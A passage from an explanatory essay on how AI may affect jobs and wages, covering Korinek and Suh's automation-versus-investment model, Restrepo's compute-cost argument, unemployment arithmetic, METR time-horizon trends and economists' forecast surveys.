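A second argument is the productivity effect, the extra demand for human work that comes from lower prices. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that standard economic models predict no lasting effect on total employment but do not clearly predict the short-run effect. Within an occupation, demand can stop growing even as prices fall. If software halved the price of an audit, most companies would still need only one a year, so their savings would mostly create jobs for people other than accountants.

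The third argument is comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system is better than people at both drug research and bookkeeping, but there is only enough computing power for one of them. Drug research earns more, so the AI does that and people do the bookkeeping. Figures in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) suggest how scarce computing power is. The paper puts the economy's total capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do a person's work, all that capacity could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people.

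AI can't need a large amount of computing for routine office work, because companies already run chatbots that answer thousands of customers. A shortage of computing protects people whose work takes a lot of it to copy, but it does little for someone whose main task costs a few cents to automate.

### Why it might not

The best-known warnings come from people who run AI companies. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear even as AI creates great wealth. Both know the technology well, but that doesn't make them experts on how quickly employers such as hospitals and insurers change their staffing.

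The strongest reason to expect a different pattern is that generative AI can do work in many occupations at once. When AT&T replaced its telephone operators, offices were hiring typists. Today, AI can do much of the work in the jobs a translator might move to, such as technical writer, paralegal or customer service agent.

Marinescu thinks this still leaves plenty of jobs, because automating work that someone has to do in person will cost too much in the medium run. Her prediction depends on robots staying expensive. She expects many people to move from intellectual to physical jobs, and those who lose their jobs in the process to face long spells of unemployment and lower earnings. Displaced workers do find new jobs in her scenario, but an insurance clerk may end up working in a care home or a warehouse, and the studies of occupational downgrading suggest that the loss of pay would last.

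AI could also displace the same person more than once, if displaced workers move into jobs that are just as exposed. Suppose one in four people who lose a job to AI also lose the next one to it, and that the chance stays the same each time. Each first layoff then leads on average to

$$\frac{1}{1-0.25} \approx 1.33$$

layoffs in total. The extra third would fall on people who had already used up savings and taken a pay cut. Nobody has yet measured the real share.

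### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh's model shows how wages could collapse while people still had work to do. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a line that rises over time. The economy needs every kind of task, just as a restaurant needs both cooking and serving, so automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but only if there is enough capital (computers, buildings and equipment) to do the automated ones.

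With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage is

$$w = \frac{A\,(1-\Phi)^2}{\left(\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2\right)^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ is capital per worker and $A$ is a productivity level of 0.5. The wage can't fall below $A$, the point at which an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Their starting point is the first row of this table, and the other rows follow from the formula:

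| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 1.17 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 1.40 |
| 82% or more | 4.6 | 0.50 |

If machines suddenly become able to do 70 percent of tasks and capital stays the same, wages fall by about a sixth, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. If capital then grows by a fifth, wages return to their old level. If machines can do 82 percent of tasks before any new investment arrives, wages fall by 64 percent, even though only people can still do the other 18 percent.

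Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at about 2 percent, much as they have for a century. In the second, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete. In the third, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up, by which time someone displaced at 52 would be about 60.

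The model also gives a condition for a permanent collapse when some hard tasks always remain. Automation has to outrun the fastest growth in capital that the economy can sustain:

$$\text{yearly share of remaining tasks automated} > \frac{0.5 - 0.04 - 0.10}{2} = 0.18$$

Here 0.5 is what a unit of capital produces in a year, 0.04 measures how impatient households are, 0.10 is the share of equipment that wears out each year, and 2 measures how reluctant households are to put off spending. At 18 percent a year, the remaining human tasks would halve about every four years. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save.

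The 18 percent threshold is probably too high for a real economy, where power plants and data centers take years to build. But shortages of chips and electricity would slow automation too, so it's hard to say which side of the race they would slow more. The model also assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks instantly, with no job search or unemployment, so it leaves out most of what happens to them in practice.

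### When the cost of computing sets wages

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes a world that already has artificial general intelligence, where computers could do any job with enough computing power. Employers would then never pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work.

A hypothetical customer-service agent can answer routine questions or settle complaints. A computer can answer an hour's worth of questions for $2 and settle an hour's worth of complaints for $40, so she can earn more by settling complaints, up to $40 an hour. If the computer's cost for complaints later falls to $15, her pay can't stay above $15. Restrepo concludes that people would still work for pay, but their pay would stop rising with the economy, and their share of national income would shrink toward zero as computing power grew.

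He distinguishes two routes to that world. If computing power is the limit, employers automate gradually, starting with the work that takes the least computing, and people have time to move to other work. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can remove work suddenly. Wages then drop for people who can do only that work, while people whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a temporary premium. Office work looks closer to the second route, since computing is already cheap enough for employers to automate a writing or coding task once a model can do it well.

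Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because "before" in Restrepo's proof means an economy with no computing power at all. Korinek and Suh's wage of 0.50 after the collapse is also exactly what their workers would earn with no capital. In both models, then, AI can't push average pay below what people could earn without machines. Today's pay is far above that level because people work with a great deal of equipment, so Restrepo's proof doesn't guarantee that today's wages would survive. He also notes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land, energy or other limited resources.

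With AGI, even a worker with a decent wage would contribute little that a computer couldn't. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, but with AGI "we would not be missed." That would make it harder for people who still have jobs to get a sense of shared purpose from them.

### What a permanent fall would require

Wages would fall permanently only if machines could do nearly everything people can do, including physical work, or if automation outpaced investment indefinitely. Customers would also have to accept machines in almost every role. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest and judge, could keep wages rising even if machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human for long. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.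 None of them has data on what customers would choose.

In both models everyone works at whatever wage the market offers. In practice, many people will not or cannot work below some wage, and employment would fall for good only if market wages dropped below that level. If AI could do a person's best work for $5 an hour, a minimum wage above $5 would leave that person without a job. Without a minimum wage, they might prefer living on benefits or with relatives to working for so little.

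These conditions are far from today's economy, where people still do most physical work. But ten years of low wages in the middle of a career would leave a worker with a permanent loss, even if wages later recovered.

### How speed turns into unemployment

The number of people that a steady stream of layoffs keeps out of work equals the number displaced each year multiplied by the average length of their search in years:

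$$\text{extra unemployed} = \text{displaced per year} \times \text{average search in years}$$

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume a labor force of 170 million:

| Displaced by AI per year | Average search | Extra unemployed | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 months | 500,000 | 0.3 points |
| 2 million | 6 months | 1 million | 0.6 points |
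| 1 million | 12 months | 1 million | 0.6 points |
| 2 million | 12 months | 2 million | 1.2 points |

Doubling either the layoffs or the length of the search doubles the effect. If layoffs doubled, searches would probably take longer too, because twice as many people would be applying for the same openings. The economy could therefore move from the first row toward the last.

At the 2026 pace of about 155,000 a year, AI-attributed job cuts add very little to unemployment. If every cut left someone searching for 4.4 months, the average implied by job-finding rates in the most exposed group, about 57,000 people would be out of work at any time, or 0.03 percent of the labor force. The Federal Reserve Board economists' estimate of a 0.2-point rise in the natural rate of unemployment is much larger because it includes everyone in exposed occupations who is searching longer, whatever ended their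 last job.

For unemployment to rise from 4 to 10 percent, as in Amodei's warning, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work. By the same formula, if job searches lasted six months, AI would have to displace about 20 million people a year, almost as many as employers now lay off or dismiss for all reasons. If searches lasted a year, it would have to displace 10 million a year. Nothing in the current data resembles either rate.

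The same job losses raise unemployment much less when they are spread over more time. If AI displaced 10 million people over 25 years and each searched for work for six months, the unemployment rate would be about 0.1 percentage points higher. Over five years, it would be 0.6 points higher, even if searches took no longer. But this calculation counts only people who are still looking for work, so someone who gives up lowers the unemployment rate without having recovered.

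### What gains in AI capability imply for jobs

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon," which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon for completing tasks with 50% reliability, measured mostly on software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

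The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

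A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for 27 hours. Suppose a model completes a 27-hour task half the time, a person checks each result, and the person redoes the work when it is wrong. If checking takes 3 hours, the person spends on average

$$3 + 0.5 \times 27 = 16.5 \text{ hours}$$

which saves 39 percent of the time. If checking takes 15 hours, the total is 28.5 hours, and it would have been quicker not to use the model. Software is often cheap to check because it either passes its tests or doesn't. A legal strategy or a hiring decision may take almost as long to judge as to make.

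AI seems to progress more slowly on tasks whose results are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers automatically and AI companies can train models on the results. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

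Companies' own data suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google published for internal use, both at 80 percent reliability. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon was only about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may exist because staff sometimes ask for things no model could do. The internal figures are still more relevant to most office workers, whose tasks tend to be messy and poorly specified.

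AI can save a lot of time without causing job losses. In the example where checking takes little time, a team could keep all its staff if customers bought 64 percent more of its work. Capability gains, like exposure scores, show which tasks employers could automate, but not how many employers will automate them. So far, few job cuts have been attributed to AI, even though models have improved very quickly.

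This is weak reassurance about the future, though. Employers can take years to reorganize around a technology and then cut many jobs at once. If AI's progress on hard-to-check work catches up with its progress on easily checked work, more occupations would face the same choice at the same time.

### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public what AI would do to the US economy. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. They gave a 47 percent chance to a "moderate" scenario in which AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, matching a human's cost and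 reliability.

According to a Forecasting Research Institute summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected the labor force participation rate (the share of adults working or looking for work) to fall in the rapid scenario from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050 to AI, equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs. The rest reflects other causes, such as an aging population. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, up from 71.2 percent in 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

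The economists expected unemployment to rise much less, from 4 to 6 percent, or by about 3 million people. In their forecast, then, most people who lose work to AI eventually stop looking for jobs, as many older displaced workers already do.

The forecasts are uncertain even if the scenario comes true. Economists' 80 percent range for labor force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. The high end is close to the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 62.2 percent, while the low end would mean that more than half of adults were neither working nor looking for work. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so better benchmarks would resolve little of the disagreement.

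The economists also answered before most of 2026's progress. AI has since improved quickly at programming, which is one part of the moderate scenario, so they might now give the faster scenarios higher odds. But the rapid scenario also requires cheap, capable robots, and gains in programming are weak evidence of progress in robotics.

Of six policies in the survey, economists most favored retraining, which 71.8 percent supported. They predicted that it would bring 2.76 million more people into the labor force by 2030 in the rapid scenario. That is a lot to expect, given that government retraining programs have often shown little effect in trials and that AI might learn the new skills before the trainees did. The economists put the chance that the government would adopt the policy at 10 percent.
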